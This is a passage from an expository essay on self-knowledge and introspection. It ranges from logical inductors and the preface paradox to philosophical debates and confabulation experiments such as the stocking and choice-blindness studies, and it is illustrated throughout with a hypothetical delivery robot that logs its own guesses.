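On any given day the sentence is still either true or false, but the price is so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can reliably tell which, and the sentence looks about 80% likely to be true. The proof requires traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes. A trader who could switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents would bring the paradox back.

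A logical inductor can also trust itself to a degree that Löb's theorem rules out for a system of proofs. Its probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ more than 95%, is roughly 95% or more, even if it now thinks φ unlikely. It also becomes confident that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function of the number of days. But it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent in general, so this part of Gödel's limit still applies.

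A logical inductor's guarantees apply to sequences of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, and they hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. If all its probabilities were set to zero on day 23, it would still count as a logical inductor. The algorithm shows that approximate self-knowledge is logically possible, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical, so it does not give the robot a usable way to get that knowledge.

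### The preface paradox and "95% of my beliefs are true"

Even without self-referential sentences, a reasoner can become inconsistent by being sensibly modest about its beliefs. The philosopher D. C. Makinson described this problem in 1965 as the paradox of the preface. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, because every long book she knows does. Both attitudes are reasonable, but her claims and her preface can't all be true.

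Moore's agent and Smullyan's visitors believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If they believe each of a hundred claims, they also believe that all hundred are true. If they then come to believe that at least one is false, they contradict themselves and so believe every statement.

Probabilities remove the conflict. Suppose the author is 99% sure of each of a hundred independent claims. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she should think the book probably contains a mistake. But she can no longer assume that being sure enough to believe each claim makes her sure enough to believe that all of them are true. This limitation seems acceptable for a robot, which can keep using each belief on its own while planning for some of them to be false.

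Even a statistical generalisation can be paradoxical if it is exact and counts itself. Suppose the robot has twenty beliefs. Nineteen are true, and the twentieth is "exactly 95% of my beliefs are true". If the twentieth is true, then 100% of the beliefs are true, so it is false. But if it is false, then nineteen out of twenty are true, which is exactly 95%, so it is true.

Changing "exactly" to "at least" removes this contradiction, because counting the generalisation as true can only raise the share of true beliefs. But when eighteen of the other nineteen beliefs are true, the generalisation is true if we count it as true and false if we count it as false, and nothing else determines which. The robot can again leave the generalisation out of the count, which hardly changes the percentage when the robot has thousands of beliefs.

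A statistical claim doesn't get around the limits on proof either. Suppose a reasoner of the kind in Löb's theorem could prove that at least 95% of everything it will ever prove is true. If it were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence and its negation. Only one of each pair would be true, so counted in these pairs, only half of what it proved would be true. By proving the 95% figure, the reasoner would therefore also prove its own consistency, which a consistent reasoner of this kind can't do.

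An estimate from the robot's log, such as "about 95% of my beliefs about gates are true", is a much weaker claim. It is defeasible and isn't about itself, and neither Löb's theorem nor Thomason's result prevents a consistent reasoner from believing it.

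## Philosophical arguments about the limits of introspection

It is logically possible for the robot to estimate how often it is wrong about gates, as long as it can observe its own guesses. Some philosophers have doubted that a mind can observe its own thoughts. Others accept that people know their own minds but deny that they do so by observation. Nearly all of them were writing about people, and some of their objections apply less readily to a machine with a monitoring module.

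### Does observing a thought disturb it?

The French philosopher Auguste Comte thought it obvious that people cannot observe their own reasoning. William James quotes his argument at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Comte argued that the same organ would have to observe and be observed, and that a thinker can't split in two so that one half reasons while the other watches. He allowed that people can observe their passions, which he placed in different organs, though he thought a strong passion makes observation impossible. He also mocked the advice to shut out all distractions, including intellectual work, before looking inward, since anyone who did so would have stopped thinking and would have nothing to observe.

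John Stuart Mill replied that people can attend to several things at once, though less well than to one, and that they can study a thought through memory a moment after having it. He believed that most of our best knowledge of our own thinking comes this second way.

James thinks Mill is right in practice, but he grants Comte that a feeling must be over before anyone can name or judge it. Saying "I feel tired" is a different state from plain tiredness, and naming the feeling briefly weakens it. The philosopher Franz Brentano had argued that nobody can doubt a mental state while apprehending it inwardly. James answers that if having feelings were enough, babies would be infallible psychologists. A psychologist also has to name and compare feelings, and people make mistakes when they name and compare anything. He concludes that introspection is difficult and fallible, like all other observation,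 and that people have to correct it as they learn more.

Comte's premise is false for a machine. A designer can put the monitoring module on its own processor, where it copies the planner's state while the planner carries on. But monitoring can still disturb the planner. If the two share a processor, keeping records leaves less time for planning. Monitoring can also change the judgement it is meant to record. If someone asks the robot how sure it is that the gate is open, and it takes a second image before answering, the log will wrongly label its confidence after two images as a quick guess. People may have a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher Hill thinks that attending to an experience can amplify it, or even create it. The robot can avoid the problem by copying its guess before it does anything else. Like Mill's method, this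 relies on memory, but the robot's memory is more reliable than a person's.

An engineer can also measure the disturbance by giving the robot the same thousand images twice, once with the monitor running and once without. If the robot normally makes the same guesses every time, but the two runs differ on thirty images, the monitor is changing about 3% of the guesses. Nobody can run this test on a person, because a person can't repeat an experience from exactly the same starting state.

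### When expectation replaces observation

Even if introspection leaves a thought undisturbed, the report of it can be wrong because it comes from something other than the thought. For example, someone who believes that shadows on snow are grey may think that one looks grey to him when it actually looks blue. Pollock uses this example against the theory that all our knowledge rests on beliefs about how things appear to us. These beliefs are supposed to need no support, either because they can't be false or because people are entitled to hold them until they find a reason not to. But the belief about how the shadow looks is false, and because it is based on a general belief about snow shadows, he has no good reason to hold it if he had no good reason for the general belief.

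If someone believes that a shadow looks grey to him when it actually looks blue, the obvious reply is that he should have paid attention to his experience, and that beliefs based on experience are still secure. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock similarly holds that a shadow's looking blue to you can by itself defeasibly justify your belief that it looks blue. But the justification then depends partly on the experience, and a listener can't tell from the words "it looks grey to me" whether the speaker consulted it.

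Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Introspection, What?*, doubts that anyone can separate introspection from expectation. If you know there is cheese in your burrito, you are more likely to judge that it tastes cheesy. If you see someone walk behind you with a red-hot poker and then feel a touch on your neck, you may judge that you feel heat, even if an ice cube touched you. Schwitzgebel thinks it is often reasonable to let such knowledge influence the judgement, but the knowledge doesn't fully determine it. Someone who suddenly went colour-blind would presumably notice, despite expecting leaves to look green.

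A sensible expectation can make a single report more accurate, but it distorts the totals when a reasoner counts its reports. Suppose the robot believes that nearly all its camera images at dusk are too dark. It logs 100 of them but measures the brightness of only 10, and finds that five are too dark. It records the other 90 as too dark because of its belief. The log lists 95 dark images out of 100, which looks like strong support for the belief, although the measurements suggest that about half are too dark.

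To prevent this, the module can mark every entry as measured or inferred, and the robot can leave the inferred ones out of its count. People don't seem to have a reliable mark of this kind, since the person who answers "grey" doesn't notice that he hasn't really looked.

### Could a rational creature be blind to its own beliefs?

Comte and Mill disagreed about whether people can observe their thoughts, but both assumed that knowing one's thoughts directly would mean observing them. Shoemaker (2010), in *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, first published in 1994, rejects that assumption. A tree exists whether or not anyone sees it, and on what he calls the broad perceptual model, a belief likewise exists whether or not its owner is aware of it. Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism fits this model, because it copies beliefs that would exist anyway. If the model is right, a creature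 could have beliefs but no inner sense to detect them. Shoemaker calls this self-blindness. A self-blind creature is rational and has the concept of belief, but it can find out what it believes only as other people could, for example by watching what it does.

A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out Shoemaker's argument about George, a man who is "self-blind", or blind to his own beliefs. George can see that something is wrong with asserting "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", so he avoids such sentences. He also realises he should give the same answer to "Do you believe it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?" If he goes on like this, nothing he says or does will reveal that he is self-blind. But then we couldn't be sure that the rest of us aren't self-blind too. Shoemaker finds it more reasonable to conclude that a rational creature can't be self-blind. In that case the broad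 perceptual model is wrong, because it implies that a rational creature could be.

*Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) replies that the argument confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George may well come to know what he believes, but it doesn't follow that he knows it by introspection.

A second argument, from another MIT OpenCourseWare handout, is that rational creatures revise their beliefs to keep them consistent, and can do this rationally only if they know what they believe. One objection is that the revision could be automatic. The reply is that a creature may also take deliberate steps to resolve a conflict between beliefs, such as doing another experiment, and these steps make sense only if it has beliefs about its own beliefs.

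We can test these arguments by removing the delivery robot's monitoring module. The robot keeps everything else, including the concept of belief, which it uses to predict what other robots will do. If the dispatcher asks whether it believes that the canal gate is open, it finds no record of such a belief and answers that it has no idea, while sending parcels through the gate. This looks like self-blindness. Shoemaker could answer that the robot isn't fully rational, because it would say "The gate is open, but I have no idea whether I believe it". That seems fair, but if we improve its reasoning until it notices the oddity, it will start answering as George does. It will then know what it believes and no longer be a clear counterexample.

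The robot is a much better counterexample when it comes to the rest of its thinking. However rational it is, it can't work out from the state of the gate that it considered and rejected the canal path this morning, or that its belief about the gate began as a quick guess. It could also resolve some conflicts without knowing about them. For example, a fixed routine might take another image whenever the radio and the camera disagree. The routine would do some of what a rational reviser does, but the robot couldn't explain why it took the image.

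Shoemaker's own view is that awareness of a mental state isn't separate from the state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the brain activity that makes up a pain might be part of the activity that makes up the belief that one is in pain, in which case the belief couldn't occur without the pain. A designer could imitate this by having the module attach a flag to the robot's belief about the gate instead of copying the belief, so that the robot could never flag a belief it didn't have.

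But when the robot discards the belief at 9:20, the flag disappears too, so the design that prevents mistakes about present beliefs can't help it generalise about past ones. For that, it needs a log of copies that outlast the original thoughts, and those copies can be wrong.

### Looking outward to find out what one believes

Everyone may answer questions the way George does. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things you would if they had asked whether there *will* be one. You think about armies and alliances, and pay no attention to your own mind. Philosophers call this the transparency account, because you look through the belief to the world.

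Alex Byrne has turned the idea into a rule, "If p, believe that you believe that p." You can apply it only after judging that p, and by then you do believe that p, so the conclusion is true even if p is false. For example, from "Stanford is south of Berkeley" you can safely conclude that you believe Stanford is south of Berkeley. The countless facts that you have no beliefs about therefore don't make the rule unreliable. The method also works for beliefs that you have never acted on. Smithies uses such beliefs in *Belief and Self-Knowledge* to argue against the view, often credited to Gilbert Ryle, that people learn what they believe by observing their own behaviour.

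A designer can give a machine some self-knowledge this way by adding only one rule, without a monitoring module. Schubert's robot does something similar when it runs its retrieval procedure to find out whether it knows something.

However, the rule supplies only the content of a present belief. Suppose the robot reaches the canal gate at 9:20, finds it shut and wants to know what it believed at 9:14. If it looks outward, it will ask whether the gate was open at 9:14. Since a gate that is shut now was probably shut six minutes ago, the robot will conclude that it believed the gate was shut, when in fact it had believed the gate was open. The psychologist Alison Gopnik reports that young children have similar trouble remembering their own false beliefs, even very recent ones.

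The robot also cannot use the rule to discover that any of its present beliefs are false. Each time it applies the rule, it gets a claim about the world and a matching claim about its beliefs, such as "the footbridge is open" and "I believe that the footbridge is open". It can never get "the footbridge is shut, but I believe that it is open". If it checks forty beliefs, it will count all forty as true, even if ten are false. To find the ten, it has to compare its present beliefs with a record of its earlier ones. To learn which kinds of belief tend to be false, it also has to know where each one came from.

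The outward method can create the belief it reports. If someone asks the robot whether it believes the towpath is longer than Mill Lane, it may have to measure both on the map. It then truthfully reports a belief it formed only after being asked. This does no harm in conversation, but a count of the beliefs the robot had been using to plan its trips would wrongly include the new one.

Desires are harder to find by looking outward. The Stanford entry gives the example of inferring "I want to go home now" from "it would be good to go home now". But people often fail to want what they judge to be good. A robot might likewise judge that it would be good to recharge while its planner is still pursuing the next delivery.

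### Recognising the same state again

If the robot has to keep records, it also has to use its labels consistently. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a worry about this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" on each day it occurs. Nothing outside the diarist's mind goes with the sensation. Today's "S" is correct only if today's sensation is of the same kind as the earlier ones, but the only evidence is that it seems so to him. Wittgenstein argues that if whatever seems right to him counts as right, it makes no sense to talk about "right" here. The diarist can't settle the matter by consulting another of his memories either, which Wittgenstein compares to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

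James had already asked who could be sure that two feelings were exactly the same. He considered this an ordinary difficulty of observation, which further knowledge could help resolve. Wittgenstein, more radically, doubted whether there was anything for the diarist to be right or wrong about.

One reply is that most mental states aren't private in this way, because they have causes and effects that other people can observe. Wittgenstein himself later imagines the diarist discovering that his blood pressure rises whenever he has the sensation. His entries then usefully show when his blood pressure is up.

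Stored records answer part of the worry for a machine, because the robot can look up exactly what it logged in March. But if the log contains only labels, rereading it can't show whether the module used "quick guess" the same way then as it does now. So the robot should also store the data the module used to choose each label, and then run today's module on the data from March. If the module now labels 20 of 100 old quick guesses as slow calculations, its use of the labels has changed. An engineer could make the same comparison, so the robot's states aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense.

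The engineer still has to decide what makes two states the same. In Pollock's account of virtual machines, physical states in different parts of a computer's memory count as the same virtual state if they play the same role in how the program works. The physical states that can play a given role form a class, and the classes for different virtual states must not overlap.

Deciding whether a particular object has returned is harder. Pollock asks whether closing a window on your screen and immediately opening one with the same content brings back the same window. He doubts that there is a definite answer, though a programmer could stipulate one. The robot's designer likewise has to choose a rule for counting repeated guesses and keep to it, because the error rate depends on it. If the robot misjudges a gate, then drops and repeats that guess three times as it approaches, the log could show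 one error or four.

According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Alvin Goldman doubts that Nichols and Stich's simple monitoring mechanism could tell a belief from a desire. He argues that whether a state is one or the other depends on what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, and that a simple mechanism couldn't detect such facts. The robot's designer can avoid this problem by tagging states when the robot forms them. A neural network whose designer supplied no tags would have to learn to tell its states apart.

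Even a good monitor can't keep every detail in its categories. According to the same entry, the philosopher Jesse Prinz distinguishes two ways of knowing one's experiences. People can sort experiences into kinds they can recognise later, but these kinds are crude. They can also "point" at a present experience with their attention and take in much more detail, but they can't express or retain that detail. The robot can retain it by storing whole images, but it still needs fairly crude kinds to generalise.

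### What "I" refers to

Each entry about the robot's own thoughts also lists their owner as "me". Ismael and Pollock argue that a sophisticated robot needs a symbol like this to connect what it perceives and wants with what it can do. But the robot can learn through introspection only that certain states are its own, and can't observe the thing that has them. In the more sceptical part of their paper, Ismael and Pollock ask whether any such thing exists.

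One argument rests on the assumption that what a mental symbol refers to depends on how the thinker uses it, perhaps together with how the thinker's body is situated in the world. The argument uses an analogy between "I" and the pointer on a satellite navigation device. The pointer might stand for itself, the device or the device's location. The device would work equally well in each case, so how it works doesn't determine what the pointer stands for. A robot's "I" can likewise do its job without referring to anything.

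It is hard to say what a robot's "I" refers to. Its body is the obvious candidate, but in one thought experiment, a robot with hands on electric carts might get new hands every night and still remember making plans that take several days to carry out. Another thought experiment involves a creature with eyes on long stalks, which sees the world from a point three feet in front of its head and takes itself to be there, though there may be nothing physical at that point. If "I" refers to something at an empty point, that thing can't be physical. But engineers build robots from only physical parts, and supposing that a robot also has a non-physical self wouldn't help explain anything it does.

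The remaining possibility is that "I" refers to nothing. The robot could then reason, like Descartes, from "I think" to "I exist", and be wrong. Ismael and Pollock call the view that there are no selves "nolipsism". They consider the argument for it strong but don't know what to conclude, because nobody can rationally believe "I do not exist". Even a simple belief such as "there is an apple in front of me" implies that I exist, and without beliefs like that we would know nothing about our surroundings.

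Pollock returned to the problem in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, where he argues that a self can exist without being an extra part. When a sculptor shapes a lump of clay into a bust of Nietzsche, she adds no material, but a new statue now exists. The statue isn't identical to the lump, because squashing it would destroy the statue but not the lump, and hollowing it out would leave the same statue made of a different lump. Pollock says that the statue supervenes on the clay, meaning roughly that they coincide for a time and that the clay's properties determine the statue's. He thinks that a person supervenes in the same way on a cognitive machine, which supervenes on a body. "I" therefore refers to a physical thing, with ordinary physical properties such as weight.

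This answer is more believable than nolipsism, although it makes "I" rather vague. Pollock thinks people identify their past selves through memory, which gives them only defeasible reasons. In some cases, such as advanced dementia or a long coma, there may be no fact about whether the person still exists. His answer also doesn't fit the creature with eyes on stalks very well, because if the creature is a physical thing that includes its whole body, its belief about where it is seems to be mistaken.

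The robot can learn from its log without settling any of this. Suppose the depot copies its software and its log into a second body. Both robots now remember guessing at 9:14 that the gate was open, and each has a defeasible reason to think "I made that guess". Deciding which of them made it wouldn't help either robot plan its next trip. If the second robot has the same kind of camera and the same quick module, the old guesses are good evidence about how reliable its own will be. If its camera is much better, they may be poor evidence, even though it remembers making them all.

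## Experiments on how well people know their own minds

Psychologists test how well people know the reasons for their choices by secretly controlling something that influences a choice, and then asking people why they made it.

### Explaining a choice

In the best-known experiment of this kind, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

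Nisbett and Wilson argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They say people instead explain a choice using general theories about what usually causes what. Hardly anyone has a theory that stockings seem better on the right, so people who choose the right-hand pair don't think of its position as a reason.

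Forgetting can't explain all such mistakes. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. The pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

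People also report being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Those who read the description therefore seem to have learned nothing about its influence that they couldn't have guessed.

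These studies can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) call Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argue that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters wanted. A shopper might suspect that an item's position affected their choice but deny it because it sounds like a silly reason.

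*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the studies test the wrong thing, because introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. This seems right. If the delivery robot's quick module favoured whatever was on the right of the image, its monitoring module could accurately record every guess and still not reveal the bias. But the robot would need to know about the bias to correct it, so introspection is less useful if this defence is correct.

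The robot could still find the bias by counting the choices in a log of its own behaviour, without any access to the cause. Nisbett and Wilson found the shoppers' bias by adding up 52 choices. Each shopper made only one, and nobody can detect a tendency from one choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and philosophers now tend to accept that people are at most modestly better than others at judging what influenced them. This conclusion is only about causes, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty".

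### Defending a choice one didn't make

A later experiment tested whether people would notice if someone swapped the option they had chosen for another. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. Three times per participant, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

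Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at once. Counting every later sign of suspicion, they detected at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. When they missed a switch, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some of their reasons fitted only the new face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised her dark hair. Others can only have come from the original choice, as when someone mentioned the woman's smile but the woman in the photograph now on the table wasn't smiling.

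Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. A listener therefore can't use a speaker's confidence to tell a true explanation from a false one. The similarity doesn't prove that people also invented their explanations of real choices, since true and false accounts can sound alike.

The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall (2010) reports a similar experiment in which people tasted or smelled two products and chose one. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

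Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, recounts that when the experimenters in the original study described the procedure to participants and asked whether they would have noticed such a switch, the vast majority were confident that they would. "I would notice" is a self-generalisation, and for most of them it was false. They may never have had a reason to doubt it, because people outside psychology experiments seldom choose one thing and receive another, so few learn how well they would detect a switch.

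Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) found in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* that people could do much better with help. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, switching three of each student's choices. For one of the three, the experimenter first handed the photograph back face down, then guided the student through the choice again for 17 to 45 minutes. He asked what the student had looked at first, how, and what happened next, but never why the student had chosen the face. Whenever the student began to justify or generalise, he brought them back to the particular moment of choosing.

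| | Noticed at once | Detected in all |
|---|---|---|
| With guided interview | 8 of 25 (32%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Without | 5 of 48 (10%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes if they go about it in the right way, but the figures support a narrower claim. To detect a switch, a student only has to remember the face, which is easier after half an hour spent recalling it. A student could remember the face perfectly and still be wrong about why they preferred it. The interviewer also knew which photographs he had switched, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints and found none. It would help to know how often students detect the switch after spending just as long recalling the faces, without being asked how they chose.

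### From single moments to general beliefs

People need many observations to generalise about their own thinking, but they rarely record them. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method for recording them, called Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments during the day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and a group of interviewers questions them about it within about 24 hours. According to the review *Inner Speech*, the interviewers encourage participants to describe only the last second or two before the beep, not how they usually think.

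This is close to the log that the robot needs. Because the beeps are random, they don't favour surprising or memorable thoughts. If someone talks silently to herself for a quarter of the day, about a quarter of the beeps should come while she is doing it. Researchers can then compare that share with how often she thinks she does it.

Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, compared questionnaires with beeper sampling in three studies. The questionnaires produced frequencies two to four times as high. At that rate, someone who was talking silently to herself at a quarter of the beeps would believe she did so at least half the time.

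If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, this wouldn't matter much. A robot that knew it always doubled its estimates could halve them. But people who gave higher answers on the questionnaire didn't clearly have higher frequencies in their samples. The correlations were close to zero, and the largest, for mental images, was only 0.29. If the true correlations are that low, no correction would help, because people's general beliefs contain almost no information about how they differ from one another.

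Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, dispute nearly all of this. They point out that the samples were far too small. With 12 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.57 and +0.57. They also object that the questionnaires didn't measure how much of the time people talk to themselves. On one, people rated how often they do it in particular situations. Comparing these ratings with reports from random moments is like comparing how often people carry umbrellas on rainy days with how often they carry them on any day. On the other, people marked a point on a line between "never" and "always", and someone who marks the middle may mean "fairly often" rather than "50% of the time".

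They also argue that sampling at random beeps must underestimate self-talk, because particular events usually set it off. This objection is weaker, because if such events lead people to talk to themselves for 10% of the day, about 10% of random beeps will still occur during self-talk.

A better reason to doubt the beeper figures is that Hurlburt's interviewers avoid asking directly whether a particular kind of experience was present. People tend to leave out what they think is irrelevant. Brinthaupt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched videos of car accidents and then described everything they could remember. They rarely mentioned that the road was dry, but almost always got this right when asked. Someone might likewise describe the bus she was looking at and leave out the words going through her head.

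How researchers ask seems to matter a great deal. *Inner Speech* describes an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire after each random beep and reported an inner monologue in about three quarters of the samples. In Hurlburt's interviews, the figure is usually only 20–25%. Both methods sampled random moments, so the difference can't come from people generalising badly across many moments. Either the questionnaire led students to report words that weren't there, or the interviews missed some inner speech.

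A fairer test would ask people the same questions about their experience in general and about single moments. *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) did this with a smartphone app. Fifty-one students first described their inner speech in general, then answered at least seven random alerts over two weeks. The general answers correlated significantly with the sampled ones on only two of the questionnaire's four scales.

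This suggests that people know some general facts about their inner speech but not others, though seven moments is a small sample. Someone who correctly believes that she talks silently to herself half the time has a 23% chance of doing so at no more than two of seven alerts, which would make her belief look badly wrong.

*Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* cites a beeper study of young adults in which inner speech occurred in 26% of samples on average, but individuals ranged from 0 to 75%. A person at the top of that range who assumed she was typical would overestimate the average by almost 50 percentage points.

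People can also forget the earlier observations they need to generalise about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who measured people's opinions and a week later led some of them to write an essay against their own view. Their opinions moved towards the essay, as usually happens when people feel they have written such an essay freely. Bem and McConnell then asked participants what their opinions had been the week before. Those whose views had changed said they had thought the same all along, while a comparison group remembered accurately. Someone who regularly misremembers in this way could sincerely conclude that she hardly ever changes her mind.

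### Doubts about the single reports

Even a perfect sample of moments is useful only if people describe each moment correctly. In a 2008 paper on the unreliability of introspection, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people often get even their current experience wrong, including large and simple features of it. For instance, many people think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. You can test this by taking a playing card without looking at it, holding it out to one side and moving it slowly towards the centre of your view while you stare straight ahead. Most people are surprised by how near the centre the card has to come before they can tell which one it is.

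The card test shows that you can't pick out details at the edge of your vision, though it doesn't quite prove that the edge *looks* blurry. But people who have done the test often change their minds about how the edge looks, despite having seen it all their lives.

Schwitzgebel also found that people's general beliefs about their experience can change with their culture. In a 1942 survey, about 71% of American students said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When he gave the same questionnaire to students in 2001, only about 18% said so. Dreams might have changed, perhaps because of colour films, but it seems more likely that at least one group was wrong about its own dreams. The students could have got their idea of what dreams are like from films, much as people get the idea that shadows on snow are grey from a general belief about snow.

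In 2007, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel published a book in which they interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about her beeper samples and argued over how much of what she said to believe. They agreed that people's generalisations about their inner lives deserve little trust. Hurlburt thought that careful questioning about single moments could largely avoid the problem, but Schwitzgebel remained much more doubtful. More interviews probably couldn't settle this, because neither had anything to compare Melanie's reports with.

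### Do people observe their thoughts or interpret them?

The errors might arise because people never observe their thoughts. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds this view, which he calls the interpretive sensory-access theory. He argues in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) that people learn about their own thoughts much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. They have extra evidence in their own case, such as inner speech and mental images. If the words "the gate's open" go through your head, you interpret them as a sign that you believe it, just as you would interpret them as a sign of a friend's belief if the friend said them aloud.

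Nichols and Stich think people have a separate mechanism that copies their beliefs and desires directly. Both theories allow for confabulation. Peters writes in *Interpretive Sensory-Access Theory and the Argument Against Introspection* that Carruthers emphasises Michael Gazzaniga's experiments on patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The Stanford entry describes one case in which Gazzaniga showed the instruction "laugh" only to the right half of a patient's brain, and the patient laughed. The left half, which controls speech, hadn't received the instruction. When Gazzaniga asked the patient why he was laughing, he answered, "You guys come up and test us every month."

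The patient seems to have experienced this as ordinary self-knowledge. Carruthers argues that the feeling of observing our own intentions is therefore no evidence that we observe them. This is a good reason not to trust the feeling, but it doesn't show that nobody ever observes an intention. Nichols and Stich think we use theory of mind, rather than the mechanism they propose, to work out what caused a laugh or a choice, so they too would expect the patient to make something up.

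Nichols and Stich support direct access by citing experiments in which people think aloud. When people multiply 36 by 24 aloud, researchers can compare the steps they report with the steps the calculation requires. In another experiment, people saw two letters, such as R and P, and decided whether the letters were in alphabetical order. They reported running through part of the alphabet, and the more letters they reported, the longer they had taken to answer. These people evidently knew something about their thinking that their behaviour didn't reveal. But running through the alphabet involves inner speech, which Carruthers agrees people can observe.

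Carruthers has more difficulty with what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, in which people report having a definite thought when the beeper sounds, but no words or images. He answers that they interpret themselves so quickly that they don't notice. Someone staring at two boxes of cereal when the beeper sounds could easily infer that she was deciding between them. This could explain cases where the surroundings suggest the thought, but it is less convincing for someone looking at a wall and thinking about her sister's wedding.

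Evidence from autism and schizophrenia could in principle decide between the theories. If people use one faculty to understand both themselves and others, damage to it should affect both abilities. If they use two, each ability should sometimes fail without the other. Nichols and Stich think that people with autism have trouble understanding other minds but can still detect their own thoughts, and that some people with schizophrenia show the reverse.

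Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking. The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé have suggested that autistic people may know as little about their own minds. Nichols and Stich disagree, citing a 1994 study in which three adults with Asperger syndrome carried Hurlburt's beeper and described their thoughts, mostly as pictures. Carruthers replies that these adults could understand other minds to some extent, so they could have interpreted their own in the same way. With only three participants, the study is weak evidence for either view.

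Some people with schizophrenia say that another person controls their movements or puts thoughts into their heads. Nichols and Stich suggest that these people's self-monitoring has broken down, while their understanding of other people remains fairly intact. Carruthers prefers an explanation that doesn't involve a monitor for beliefs and desires. People normally predict the results of their own movements, and if the prediction fails, a movement can feel like someone else's. He treats inner speech as a kind of action, so the same fault could make people's own silent words seem foreign. Both explanations fit the symptoms, and under either, a person who says "this thought isn't mine" has still noticed the thought.

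Later experiments have made a single faculty more plausible for at least some self-knowledge. In 2021 Toby Nicholson, David Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, reported that autistic children and teenagers were less accurate than others when they judged their own thinking explicitly, but did as well as others on an implicit task of the kind that researchers use with animals. Non-autistic adults also did worse on the explicit task, but not the implicit one, when they had to read other people's minds at the same time.

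This fits Proust's distinction between procedural metacognition and explicit thought about one's own mind. It doesn't refute Nichols and Stich, because judging how well one is doing requires reasoning about one's mental states as well as detecting them, and they expect that reasoning to use the theory of mind. The Stanford entry calls the evidence for such parity between self and others contentious and says complete parity is probably impossible to defend. Even Carruthers accepts that people have evidence about themselves that nobody else has. It is still disputed whether they ever detect a belief or decision without interpreting anything.

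### Which findings apply to a machine

A designer doesn't have to wait for the answer, because she can build either kind of mechanism. She also doesn't have to accept human error rates. People miss most switched photographs because of how human memory and attention work. A robot could detect almost every switch by storing an image of its choice and comparing it with what it received.

The experiments show that a reasoner can give fluent, detailed and confident reasons for its choices without having observed those reasons. The participants who defended the wrong photograph were intelligent adults who coped well with everyday life, so general competence doesn't guarantee accurate self-reports either. Whether a machine has the same fault depends on whether the part that explains a decision can read a record of how another part made it, which the left half of the patient's brain could not do.

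A machine that learned from human writing might also say it chose a pair of stockings for their quality just because people say this, even if it chose them in a quite different way.

The methods of these experiments probably carry over to artificial reasoners better than the results do. An engineer could show a robot the same four parcels in every possible order, erase its memory between trials and measure how much position affects that one robot's choices. Nisbett and Wilson could only measure the effect of position across a group of shoppers, so they couldn't tell which shoppers it had influenced.

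### Does reflection make beliefs more reliable?

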